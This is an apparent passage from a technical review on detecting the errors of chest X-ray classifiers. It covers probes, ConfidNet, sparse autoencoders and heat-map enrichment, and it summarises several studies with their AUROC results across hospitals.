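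Wrong labels do more damage when training an error predictor than when training the classifier, because real misses are rare. The hypothetical hospital with 10,000 films had 9,275 negative calls for pneumothorax, 60 of them wrong. If the report-reading software wrongly assigned a pneumothorax to 1% of the other 9,215 films, it would add 92 false "misses" to the 60 real ones. Most of the errors the predictor learns from would then be labeling errors.

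### Errors on the classifier's own training films

A large network can nearly memorise its training set, so the films that trained the classifier may give an error predictor few mistakes to learn from, even though they are already labelled and far more numerous than held-out films. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) reports results for a classifier that sorted small photographs into a hundred classes. It was right on 95.56% of its training images and 65.96% of the held-out ones, so its error rate was almost eight times as high on new images.

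An error predictor trained on images that the classifier has memorised has too few errors to learn from, and those errors are unrepresentative. The classifier correctly predicts difficult films that it would get wrong if they were new films from a hospital, because training has already pushed their activations towards the right answer. The remaining errors are on images that the classifier failed to memorise, and many of these may be mislabelled.

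Even so, Corbière and colleagues got better results when they trained the error predictor on the training images rather than on held-out images in five of six comparisons, which covered five image collections, one of them with two networks. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which is high when a large share of the flags are justified. For one network on handwritten digits, this area fell from 57% to 33% when they used held-out images. The held-out sets contained only a tenth of the images, and the digit classifiers were over 97% accurate, so there were hardly any errors to learn from. In the sixth comparison, on the collection with a hundred classes, held-out images raised the area slightly, from 73.68% to 73.85%.

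Chest X-ray classifiers make many more mistakes than digit classifiers, at least false positives, so held-out films are the better choice for training their error predictors. Missed findings are harder to collect. A developer may need tens of thousands of held-out films to find a few hundred misses, and can't then use those films to train the classifier.

### One predictor or several

A single linear predictor for positive and negative calls together can fail completely. In the earlier example, one feature has a mean of 0 in films without the finding and 2 in films with it, and the threshold is 1. Most errors lie close to the threshold, so a higher value makes an error less likely among positive calls but more likely among negative calls. A linear model has to give the feature the same sign for both, so its error-detection AUROC over all decisions is 0.5. Adding the call as a second input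 doesn't help, because the feature still has only one slope. Two linear models, one for each kind of call, each reach about 0.80, like the margin. A non-linear model could learn the reversal by itself, but it would have to use some of the few available errors to do so.

Choosing between one predictor per finding and one for all findings is harder. Separate predictors suit the clinical purpose, since a missed effusion and a missed pneumothorax look very different, but a rare finding may have only a few dozen misses. A shared predictor has more errors to learn from, but it can easily learn just which findings the classifier is bad at. A reasonable compromise is to share the weights across findings and give each finding its own constant. The AUROC should still be measured within each finding, so that the constants can't inflate it.

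An error predictor's performance on its own training films does not show how well it will work on new ones. With 1,024 activations per film and up to 1,025 films, a linear model can almost always separate the classifier's right decisions from its wrong ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, limits this overfitting, and the developer uses the second group of patients to set its strength.

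Most evidence on whether to use a non-linear model comes from outside radiology. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested linear models trained on the activations of language models that answer medical questions. Adding a hidden layer raised the AUROC by only 0.037 on average. An even simpler method scores each answer along the line between the average activations of the two classes. It beat logistic regression by 0.070 on the style of text least like the training data. If the same holds for images, the simplest predictor may also work best at a new hospital.

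### ConfidNet

The procedure above trains on a binary target, 0 when the classifier is right and 1 when it is wrong. ConfidNet, the method in the 2019 paper, uses a graded target, the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. If a classifier outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes and the second is correct, the target is 0.2, not the highest probability, 0.7. The classifier is always right when the target is above 1/2 and always wrong when it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Computing the target requires the true label, so ConfidNet has to estimate it for new images.

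ConfidNet has five fully connected layers, which take the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer and output a number ĉ between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of (ĉ − c)², where c is the target. In a second phase, the developer copies the classifier's convolutional layers and fine-tunes the copy to predict c, with dropout off and a lower learning rate. The original classifier is unchanged, but each image must then pass through two full networks. The second phase raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 72.7% to 73.7% on the hundred-class photographs, which may not justify the extra computation.

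In *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, the extended version of the work, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) report that adding layers to ConfidNet made no difference. They also tried training it to predict directly whether a decision was right or wrong, or to rank right decisions above wrong ones. Both alternatives did worse than the graded target, possibly because that target carries information even when there are few errors. In these tests, which used digits, photographs and road scenes, ConfidNet was generally a better measure of confidence than the classifier's highest class probability.

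On a chest X-ray classifier, the target goes wrong if the threshold isn't 0.5. With a threshold of 0.20, positive calls get these targets:

| Probability p | Target if the call is right | Target if the call is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

For positive calls between 0.20 and 0.50, ConfidNet would learn to assign higher confidence to false positives than to true ones. Replacing p with σ(m), where m is the margin, fixes this by moving the threshold to 0.5. The values in the first row then become 0.63 if the call is right and 0.37 if it is wrong.

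The arithmetic also shows where any improvement on the classifier's own confidence has to come from. Let q be the true share of films with the finding among all films with the same activations. With a threshold of 0.5 and unlimited training data, the best estimate of the target is

ĉ = q·p + (1 − q)(1 − p).

If the activations add no information beyond p, and p is accurate, then q = p and the estimate becomes p² + (1 − p)². This ranks decisions in the same order as the highest probability does. For a positive call at p = 0.9, the estimate is 0.82. If the activations indicate that only 30% of such films have the finding, it falls to 0.34. ConfidNet can therefore help only on films where the activations indicate a different probability from the classifier's.

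### Probes for disease and probes for error

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer of a frozen network. Researchers mostly use probes to find out what a layer contains, so they train the probes to predict a disease. A high AUROC for a disease probe doesn't mean that it can find the network's mistakes, because the probe may miss the disease on the same films as the network.

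The two kinds of probe are still closely related. A negative call is wrong exactly when the disease is present, so an error probe for negative calls is a disease probe trained only on films that the classifier called negative. This restriction matters because it removes the obvious cases. A disease probe trained on all films can score well by recognising large pneumothoraces that the classifier already found, which does not help to find the small ones it missed.

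*Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (2018) first trains a probe at every layer to predict the correct class, which for radiographs would be the disease. A second model then learns to predict from the outputs of all the probes whether the network's final answer is right. For instance, it can learn how often the final answer is wrong when the early probes point to effusion and the late ones don't. Each probe reduces its layer to a few numbers, so the second model needs far fewer examples of errors to learn from than one that takes thousands of raw activations as input.

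Some evidence supports including early layers. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used probes to track the confidence of two 18-layer networks trained on CheXpert films. One network's training films contained an artificial mark that always accompanied the disease. The probes became overconfident in the earliest layers when the mark was noise spread over the whole image, but only in later layers when the mark was confined to one spot.

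Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, looked for the same pattern with real shortcuts. They attached 17 probes to the frozen ResNet-50 in MedCLIP, a network that learned from radiographs and medical text, placing one after each of its 16 building blocks and one after the final averaging step. On NIH films, the last probe detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.839. Confidence, measured as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, stayed low through the first 13 blocks. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 on films with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 on the others. Among films without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher when a drain was present, which fits a shortcut confined to one spot.

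The evidence is thin, however. The AUROC was 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without, a much smaller gap than the one between the 0.940 and 0.770 that Pedersen and colleagues cite for an earlier DenseNet-121. Another network had supplied the drain labels for films without a pneumothorax. It labelled 46% of them as having a drain, which seems too many, and when the researchers looked at five images themselves, three films labelled "no drain" had a visible one. A second test, on whether the scanner acts as a shortcut in Spanish films, had only four pneumothorax cases from one of the two manufacturers. The probes also predict disease rather than error, and the distance of a probe's output from 0.5 doesn't distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one. The 17 probes could serve as inputs to an error predictor, but the experiment didn't include one.

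Choosing the best of 17 probes, one per layer, by their scores on the test films will overstate how well that probe performs. In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) trained one probe per layer to predict the right answer to questions about medical images. They chose the layer on a separate validation set, which avoids this bias.

### A pneumothorax probe that relied on drains

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested what a disease probe has learned. They asked five vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text, about NIH chest X-rays, including 432 with a pneumothorax and 432 without. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no" to all 864 pneumothorax questions, often with a fluent description of healthy lungs.

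Kale and Bajwa then trained a linear probe for pneumothorax on each model's last-layer activations at the point where it begins its answer. They used five-fold cross-validation (training on four fifths of the films and testing on the rest, five times over) and kept each patient's films in the same fold. They also computed the margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". The table leaves out the fifth model, which answered "no" to nearly everything.

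| Model | Pneumothoraces detected | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Probe, positives without drains | Probe, SIIM-ACR films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 38% | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.631 | 0.891 |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.598 | 0.851 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 0.641 | 0.613 | 0.411 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.421 | 0.716 |

For Lingshu, the AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.598 when the positive films included only those without a chest drain. A large part of the apparent detection of pneumothorax was therefore detection of the chest drains used to treat it. Only 92 positive films remained, so these AUCs are uncertain by about 0.07 either way, and a model rather than a radiologist judged whether a drain was visible. The drop of 0.188 is still too large to be explained by chance.

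Two further checks were more favourable to the probes. Removing the drain-encoding direction from the activations changed the AUC by at most 0.067. On SIIM-ACR, a collection in which radiologists outlined each pneumothorax, the AUC rose for all four models. Kale and Bajwa treat this as the decisive test. It shows that the probes can work when the labels are good. However, an outline confirms only that a pneumothorax is present, and a drain may lie beside it, so the probes could still be relying partly on drains.

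Kale and Bajwa conclude that the two failing models represent the pneumothorax internally but suppress it at the output. However, for three of the four models, the margin ranked the NIH films better than the probe did, so the probes were repeating information that had already reached the output. The cut-off between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place, much as it was for edema on the Stanford films.

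HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" for every film, so they were wrong on every film with a pneumothorax and right on all the others. For these two models, this disease probe is therefore also an error probe, and its AUCs of 0.613 and 0.545 are error-detection AUROCs. The margin's AUROCs were slightly higher, at 0.641 and 0.586.

If the classifier relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, an error predictor that also relies on them will rate the classifier's missed pneumothoraces as reliable predictions. A developer can check for this by testing the error predictor only on films that a person has labelled as drain-free.

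### Critical neurons and sparse features

A developer can look for the few activations that matter to a particular prediction instead of using all of them. *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) defines the critical neurons of a layer as the smallest set whose activations contain all of the layer's information about the output. Finding this set exactly is impractical, so the method uses a statistical selection procedure that limits the share of wrongly chosen neurons. It then clusters the X-rays by the activations of the chosen neurons, without using labels. The network should have reached its answers in a similar way for X-rays in the same cluster.

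Vu and colleagues applied this to 1,035 positive calls for pneumonia by CheXNet. Overall, 60.6% of the calls were right. In one group of 150 films only 36.7% were right, and in another group of 180 it was 91.3%. The percentages imply the following counts:

| Group | Calls | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 150 | 55 | 95 |
| Reliable | 180 | 164 | 16 |
| All others | 705 | 408 | 297 |
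| Total | 1,035 | 627 | 408 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the unreliable group's low precision, because 150 calls picked at random would have a precision within about 8 points of 60.6% in 95% of cases. But flagging the group would catch only 95 of the 408 false positives (23%). Ranking the three groups by precision gives an error-detection AUROC of about 0.65. Chapagai and colleagues got 0.61 to 0.69 for positive calls using the margin alone, but on different films and findings, so the comparison is rough. Vu and colleagues don't compare the groups with CheXNet's own probabilities in this example, and the unreliable group may consist largely of calls close to the threshold. They also don't describe testing the two precisions on a second set of films.

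Sparse autoencoders offer another way to break the activations into meaningful parts. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations h as a longer list of features f, most of which are zero for any given image, and then reconstructs h from them. A common version computes

f = max(0, W·h + b) and ĥ = V·f + c,

and trains the weights to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σf. The second term penalises active features, so each image has to make do with a few. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) used this on a mammogram classifier and expanded 2,048 activations to 16,384 features. It took the activations from individual patches of the image, which could preserve small lesions that averaging over the whole film would dilute.

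On chest radiographs, researchers have used sparse autoencoders mainly for explanation. *CXR-LanIC* (2025) cites work by Abdulaal and colleagues on generating radiology reports, and *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies them to a model that handles both images and text. The closest work to error detection is *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), which studies a classifier trained on films that show a drain in every case of pneumothorax. An AI model examines rows of films with highlights on the patches where one feature is strongest, and assesses whether the feature marks a spurious cue, such as a drain, a wire or the edge of the image. Such an audit could identify features for an error predictor to monitor. A brief search found no work testing whether sparse features detect errors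 by a chest X-ray classifier.

### Predicting errors without activations

An error predictor doesn't have to use activations. In *CheXbreak*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2021) had access only to the outputs of ten ensemble classifiers from the top of the public CheXpert leaderboard. They tested the classifiers on five findings, using 700 studies (902 images) labelled by radiologists. For each finding, they chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity on part of the data and recorded which decisions were wrong.

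To test whether simple facts about the patient and the examination predict errors, they first fitted 50 logistic regressions, one for each pair of classifier and finding. Age was significant in 24 of them. The presence of a lateral view was significant in two, about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% level. Even for age, the odds ratios averaged over the classifiers were barely above 1, with intervals from about 0.5 to 1.9, so older patients did not consistently get more wrong decisions. Other findings on the film sometimes predicted errors too. Support devices predicted errors about effusion for four classifiers, and pneumothorax did so for five.

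The main experiment trained LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict the classifier's errors from three sets of inputs. The baseline, which required no training, was the distance between the classifier's output and the threshold.

| Input | Mean AUROC for errors |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and the views taken | 0.595 |
| Distance to the threshold, untrained | 0.751 |
| Clinical data and the output for the same finding | 0.881 |
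| Clinical data and the outputs for all five findings | 0.880 |

With the output for the same finding, the AUROC ranged from 0.794 for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) to 0.961 for consolidation. The outputs for the other four findings added nothing.

An AUROC of 0.88 from the output and a few clinical facts is a high bar for any method that uses activations, but part of it probably comes from pooling positive and negative calls. The untrained distance treats the two alike, whereas LightGBM sees the output itself and can learn that positive calls for a rare finding are usually wrong. A made-up example in the paper's appendix shows how far this alone can go. Among 50 studies, a classifier makes 13 positive calls, ten of them wrong, and 37 negative calls, two of them wrong. A score that trusts every negative call and distrusts every positive one has an AUROC of

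(1 + 35/38 − 2/12)/2 = 0.88.

Chen and colleagues report a single AUROC per finding, so it is unclear how well their predictors would do on positive and negative calls separately. A fairer baseline would also use labelled films to fit the relation between the margin and error, with a separate curve for each kind of call.

They also tried to correct errors automatically, by reversing the decisions most likely to be wrong. They did this only if, on the training studies, more than half of the reversals were correct and the reversals recovered at least as many true cases as they lost. The F1 score rose by 0.008 for consolidation (95% interval 0.005 to 0.010) with the predictor that used one output, and by 0.003 for edema (0.001 to 0.006) with the predictor that used all five. It hardly changed for the other three findings.

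Tuning the thresholds for F1 might have produced the same small gains without an error predictor. The original thresholds maximised sensitivity plus specificity, not F1, and reversing the positive calls just above a threshold has the same effect as raising it.

The appendix example also shows why reversing decisions is riskier than flagging them. Its error predictor has an AUROC of about 0.98. Reversing the ten most suspect decisions corrects eight false positives but turns two correctly detected cases into misses. Errors fall from 12 to six, but the classifier detects only one of the five patients with the disease instead of three, and its F1 score drops from 0.33 to 0.25. If the ten decisions were flagged instead, a radiologist would review those films and could keep the two true cases.

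## Checking where in the image the evidence lies

Most of the error predictors above use activations averaged over positions, so they don't show whether the evidence for a pneumothorax came from the edge of the lung or from a metal marker in the corner of the film. A heat map, also called a saliency map, colours the parts of the radiograph that contributed most to a score. A reader who sees the colour in an implausible place may distrust the prediction. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) note in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* that many large vendors already mark the location of findings in their products, so hospital staff may see a heat map even if they can't read the activations.

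### Building the map

The usual map for a DenseNet-121 is the class activation map. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced it for photographs in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, and Rajpurkar and colleagues used it to show which areas of a film CheXNet relied on. To compute a finding's logit, the network averages each of its last 1,024 maps over the 10 × 10 positions and applies the finding's weights. The class activation map applies the same weights without averaging:

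M(u, v) = Σ w_k · A_k(u, v), summed over the 1,024 maps k.

This gives one 10 × 10 grid per finding. Positions with positive values raise the finding's score, and those with negative values lower it. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the radiograph, so on a 320-pixel image each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. On a film 40 centimetres wide, each cell is about four centimetres wide, which is coarse for a pleural line one millimetre wide.

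Many networks don't average before a single linear layer. For these, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed *Grad-CAM*, which replaces the weights with gradients. It computes how much the logit changes with each activation of map k, averages these gradients over all positions to get α_k, and keeps only the positive part of the weighted sum:

L(u, v) = max(0, Σ α_k · A_k(u, v)).

In a DenseNet-121, each activation affects the logit only through the average, so its gradient at every position and α_k both equal w_k/100. Grad-CAM is then the class activation map divided by 100, with negative values set to zero. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight NIH films. After they multiplied Grad-CAM by 100, the two calculations agreed to within 0.000016, on maps with a peak of 31.25.

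Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values in Grad-CAM because these probably belong to other objects in the photograph. On a radiograph, negative values can also be evidence against the finding, which a Grad-CAM picture does not show.

### The map adds up to the logit

The class activation map and the logit use the same activations and the same weights. Let H and W be the height and width of the grid. Writing out the average in the formula for the logit gives

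z − b = Σ_k w_k · (1/HW) · Σ_{u,v} A_k(u, v).

Changing the order of the two sums gives

z − b = (1/HW) · Σ_{u,v} Σ_k w_k · A_k(u, v) = (1/HW) · Σ_{u,v} M(u, v),

and therefore

Σ_{u,v} M(u, v) = HW(z − b).

The earlier film had a logit of −1.0 for effusion. If the constant b is −3.0, the 100 cells of its map must average 2.0 and so add up to 200. That total could come from ten cells at the base of the lung with 20 each, from all 100 cells with 2 each, or from a single cell over a metal marker. All three cases give the same probability, 0.27, and the same margin (the distance from the threshold on the logit scale).

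A map from such a network therefore shows how the evidence already counted in the score is distributed over the image, and is not a second measurement of whether the finding is present. Some displays overlap with the score even more. *CheXpedition* (2020), for example, multiplied each map by the output probability, so confident predictions looked brighter.

Location could still help find errors, because the margin doesn't depend on it. A radiologist would trust the effusion call with evidence at the base of the lung more than the one with evidence on a marker, even though both have the same score. But many false positives have their evidence in a reasonable place. A nipple shadow that the classifier mistakes for an opacity lies over the lung, and a chest drain lies close to the pneumothorax it treats. A location check can only catch errors whose evidence is out of place, and how common these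 are has to be measured.

### A test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 76,491 NIH radiographs, which reached average AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.837 over the 14 findings. They then tested both networks on 21,834 other NIH films, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from Hanoi. The three sources shared up to twelve findings, which gave 303,768 decisions per network. The reference standard for the Stanford and Hanoi films was the consensus of several radiologists.

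To turn each map into one number, they computed its anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the map's total inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers).

The chest region is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the lungs and heart, slightly widened and extended at the lower corners, where effusions collect. If this region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the positive values in the map, then E = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which is close to the typical value for the DenseNet-121. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. Dividing by the region's size matters because hospitals frame the chest differently, so the region's share of the image varies.

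Enrichment shows whether the evidence lies in the chest, not whether it lies where the particular finding should be. Evidence for an effusion therefore counts as much at the top of the lung as at the base. However, software can compute enrichment for every new film without a radiologist having to outline the finding.

Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues wrote down three hypotheses:

1. For positive calls of the same finding, maps are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital than at the NIH.
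2. False positives have less concentrated maps than true positives.
3. Adding enrichment to the classifier's confidence improves error detection at a new hospital.

For the DenseNet-121, the hypothesis about concentration was right when each finding was considered separately. At Stanford, the maps were less concentrated than at the NIH for five of six findings, with a drop of 0.23 for an enlarged heart and 0.19 for pneumothorax. In Hanoi, they were less concentrated for four of ten. No finding showed a clear rise at either site. Yet the median over all positive calls barely changed, from 1.60 at the NIH to 1.59 at both other sites, probably because the mix of findings hid the change. Infiltration, a vague label for shadowing in the lung, made up 22% of the NIH positive calls and had the least concentrated maps of the ten findings compared. The Stanford labels don't include it, and its absence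 raised the overall median there.

For the transformer, some findings became more concentrated and others less. A change in enrichment can therefore be used to detect that the images have changed, but not to tell whether the decisions have become worse.

### Right and wrong positive calls

Between 47% and 66% of positive calls were wrong, depending on the network and the site. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors (0.5 is chance) with the margin, enrichment and two combined scores. The first combined score uses the margin and the mirror gap, which is the difference between the network's outputs for a film and its mirror image. The second adds enrichment.

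| Network and site | Positive calls (wrong) | Margin | Enrichment | Margin and mirror gap | With enrichment added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 9,296 (5,908) | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 480 (226) | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 1,160 (656) | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 9,603 (6,267) | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
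| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 679 (330) | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 1,502 (946) | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment did worse than the margin in all six rows and was close to chance in five. The evidence behind false positives was in the chest, like the evidence behind true positives. For the DenseNet-121, fewer than 3% of positive calls had an enrichment below 1. Even if all of these calls were false positives, flagging them would have caught at most about 6% of the false positives at any site.

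The exception is the DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, where enrichment reached 0.618. Much of this probably comes from pooling findings. The network made 195 positive calls for infiltration there, but only 58 films had it, so at least 70% of those calls were wrong. Their maps were also among the least concentrated, so enrichment partly acts as a score that marks every infiltration call as unreliable, which would look informative in such data. When each finding was taken separately, enrichment's median AUROC in Hanoi was 0.53. Across all three sites, Chapagai and colleagues had enough right and wrong calls from the DenseNet-121 for 20 such comparisons. Enrichment beat chance in three of them and beat the margin in 14. For the transformer, it beat chance in none of 23 comparisons and beat the margin in 18.

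Adding enrichment to the confidence scores helped very little. With the weights fitted on NIH patients, the largest gain was 0.0048, for the transformer at Stanford, and the 95% intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

Adding enrichment to the DenseNet-121's combined score made it worse by 0.023 in Hanoi. Among NIH calls with the same margin and mirror gap, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the fitted score gave enrichment a small negative weight, −0.071. The relation was reversed in Hanoi, and a score refitted on Hanoi films gave enrichment a weight of +0.348. Even then, the gain was only 0.009, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.024. The margin alone scored 0.685 in Hanoi, better than either combined score from the NIH, so the mirror gap had also transferred badly.

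Chapagai and colleagues aren't sure why the relation reversed. Besides the mix of findings, they mention differences in the films, since the Hanoi set contains only postero-anterior views, and errors in the NIH labels. If the report-reading software missed a real finding, a correct positive prediction counts as a false positive, even though its map points to a real lesion.

If the Hanoi hospitals had kept only half of the DenseNet-121's 1,160 positive calls, a random 580 would have contained about 328 false positives. The 580 with the highest enrichment would have contained about 292, and the 580 with the largest margins about 244. At the NIH, the calls with the highest enrichment were wrong slightly more often (64.8%) than positive calls in general (63.6%).

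To check whether another kind of map would do better, they repeated part of the analysis with LIME and SHAP, which don't use the last feature maps the way Grad-CAM does. LIME blanks out patches of the image 1,000 times and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the score. SHAP, in the version they used, estimates each pixel's contribution by comparing the film with 50 background films. Both methods take far more computation than Grad-CAM, so they ran on at most 500 films per site. For the DenseNet-121, enrichment from LIME had an AUROC of 0.496 at the NIH, 0.411 at Stanford and 0.600 in Hanoi. The AUROC for SHAP was also below chance at the NIH and above it in Hanoi, so the reversal wasn't peculiar to Grad-CAM. For the transformer, the AUROCs for both methods stayed between 0.470 and 0.544.

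They needed these methods most for the transformer. It doesn't average over positions, so the identity doesn't apply to it, and its Grad-CAM maps agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP.

### Missed findings

For negative calls, enrichment did carry information, but in reverse. Missed findings had more concentrated maps than correct negatives.

| DenseNet-121 | Negative calls (missed findings) | Margin | Enrichment | Enrichment in reverse order |
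|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 120,640 (4,092) | 0.830 | 0.351 | 0.649 |
| Stanford | 5,280 (595) | 0.697 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| Hanoi | 34,828 (985) | 0.842 | 0.221 | 0.779 |

Chapagai and colleagues describe these cases as near misses. If a film shows faint signs of a finding, the positive values in the map cluster around them, even though the total is too low for a positive call. Without such signs, the map has only stray positive values, which can lie anywhere. Dividing by the total makes the two maps comparable however weak they are.

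A near miss also has a small margin, so most of this information was already in the score. With the weights fitted at the NIH, enrichment added at most 0.0018 to the AUROC for the DenseNet-121 and 0.0076 for the transformer. Refitting the weights on labelled films from each new site helped more. The gain at Stanford was 0.030 for the DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer, and the gain in Hanoi was 0.024 for the DenseNet-121. All three intervals exclude zero, which makes this the best result for heat maps in the test.

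The gains from refitting the score at Stanford may partly reflect differences between findings. More than half of the DenseNet-121's misses there, about 310 of 595, involved edema or an enlarged heart. Among the NIH positive calls, enlarged hearts also had the most concentrated maps. A refitted score could therefore improve by rating negative calls with concentrated maps as less reliable, which is close to identifying the finding. The published gains pool all findings, so we can't tell from them how much would remain within each one. Chapagai and colleagues also added the refitted analyses to their original plan and label them exploratory.

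### Thresholds that failed at Stanford

Edema and enlarged hearts account for most of the misses because the NIH thresholds didn't suit the Stanford films. The DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of edema cases at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. For an enlarged heart, its sensitivity dropped from 40.9% to 13.6%, or about 30 of 220 cases. The transformer didn't detect any edema.

Ranking held up much better. The DenseNet-121's average AUROC for detecting the eight findings that the two sites share fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, and the transformer's from 0.844 to 0.803. Even for edema, their AUROCs at Stanford were 0.83 and 0.76. The transformer's sensitivity rose for some findings, from 0.495 to 0.700 for atelectasis at Stanford and from 0.202 to 0.447 for fibrosis (scarring of the lung) in Hanoi. The same thresholds thus produced a different mix of errors at each hospital.

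Heat maps would hardly have revealed that the DenseNet-121 missed most of the enlarged hearts at Stanford. It made 34 positive calls for an enlarged heart, and about 30 were right, so a doctor who looked at the maps for those calls would have thought the classifier was doing well. It called the other 190 enlarged hearts negative, and a display that explains only positive calls shows no map for them. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that a hospital with some labelled local films should use them to reset the thresholds and confidence scores before using them for heat maps.

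### Limits of the test

The NIH labels come from reports and are noisy, which affects the error counts at the NIH and the weights fitted there. Some findings were rare at the new sites. Stanford had only ten films with a lung lesion and 16 with a pneumothorax, so the test provides little evidence about missed pneumothoraces, which matter most in an emergency department.

It also covers only one summary of each map. Enrichment can't distinguish the correct lung from the other one, and a measure that compares the map with the usual location of each finding might do better. The methods often disagreed about the same call, and nobody has tested whether that disagreement predicts errors here. Chapagai and colleagues also didn't try the attribution methods designed for transformers. They ran no reader study, so their results apply to an automatic check and not to a radiologist interpreting the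 map.

### Other evidence on maps and correctness

A map is useless if it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Grad-CAM mostly passes this test. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared several kinds of map on pneumonia films and found that Grad-CAM maps changed the most when they randomised the network's weights or the training labels. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer of their DenseNet-121, the new maps had a correlation of only 0.03 with the old ones.

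Some results support using maps to look for mistakes. Selvaraju and colleagues report that maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave the same answers, and helped uncover bias in a dataset. Both findings concern a network as a whole rather than individual predictions. On chest radiographs, *Evaluation of Scalability and Degree of Fine-Tuning of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a study of COVID-19 screening, used Grad-CAM to connect false positives and missed cases with port catheters and pacemakers. It also showed a radiograph that the network classified correctly for the wrong reason, so a misplaced map doesn't always mean a wrong answer. The study gave single examples and did not count how often a misplaced map accompanies an error.

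In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 maps and found that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest. They rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. Because all 100 maps came from correctly classified films, the ratings can't show whether plausibility distinguishes correct from incorrect predictions. The enrichment results suggest that maps for false positives would have focused on the chest about as often.

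Classifiers commonly locate an abnormality correctly but give it the wrong name. *A Curriculum Learning Strategy to Enhance the Accuracy of Classification* describes a network that labeled nodules as consolidation and consolidation as nodules, although its map had located the abnormality well. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) studied this systematically in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, using 1,528 maps from three networks applied to films from Hanoi. They made the maps with Integrated Gradients, which assigns each pixel a contribution to the network's output. When a network named the wrong finding, its map still fell on real abnormalities 9.8% more than their chance calculation predicted.

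Zain and colleagues also divided missed findings into "attentive" misses, where the map highlighted the abnormality, and "blind" misses, where it did not. For one of the networks, 51.4% of misses were attentive, including every missed enlarged heart. This fits the near misses that Chapagai and colleagues found. However, Zain and colleagues' method of selecting maps excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis, and their DenseNet-121 narrowly failed the random-weights test.

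A correct prediction can also come with a map that points to the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues compared seven kinds of map with outlines that radiologists drew on CheXpert films. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its highest point fell inside the finding 29% less often than the point other radiologists chose. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For support devices, such as tubes and wires, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.969, yet the map pointed to the device only 36% of the time. Flagging predictions whose maps missed the finding would therefore have flagged many correct ones.

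Saporta and colleagues explain that a bad map can mean the network used the wrong part of the image, the map misrepresents what the network used, or both. No one can tell which from the map alone. If only the map is wrong, a hospital that trusts it would reject a good classifier.

In the same work, the overlap between the map and the radiologists' outline rose with the classifier's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.29 over all findings and 0.69 for effusion. Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps may be safer to use beside confident positive calls. For detecting errors, though, this correlation is a reason to expect the map to add little to the confidence score. Measuring the overlap also requires an outline of the true finding, and a hospital that had one would already know whether the call was right.

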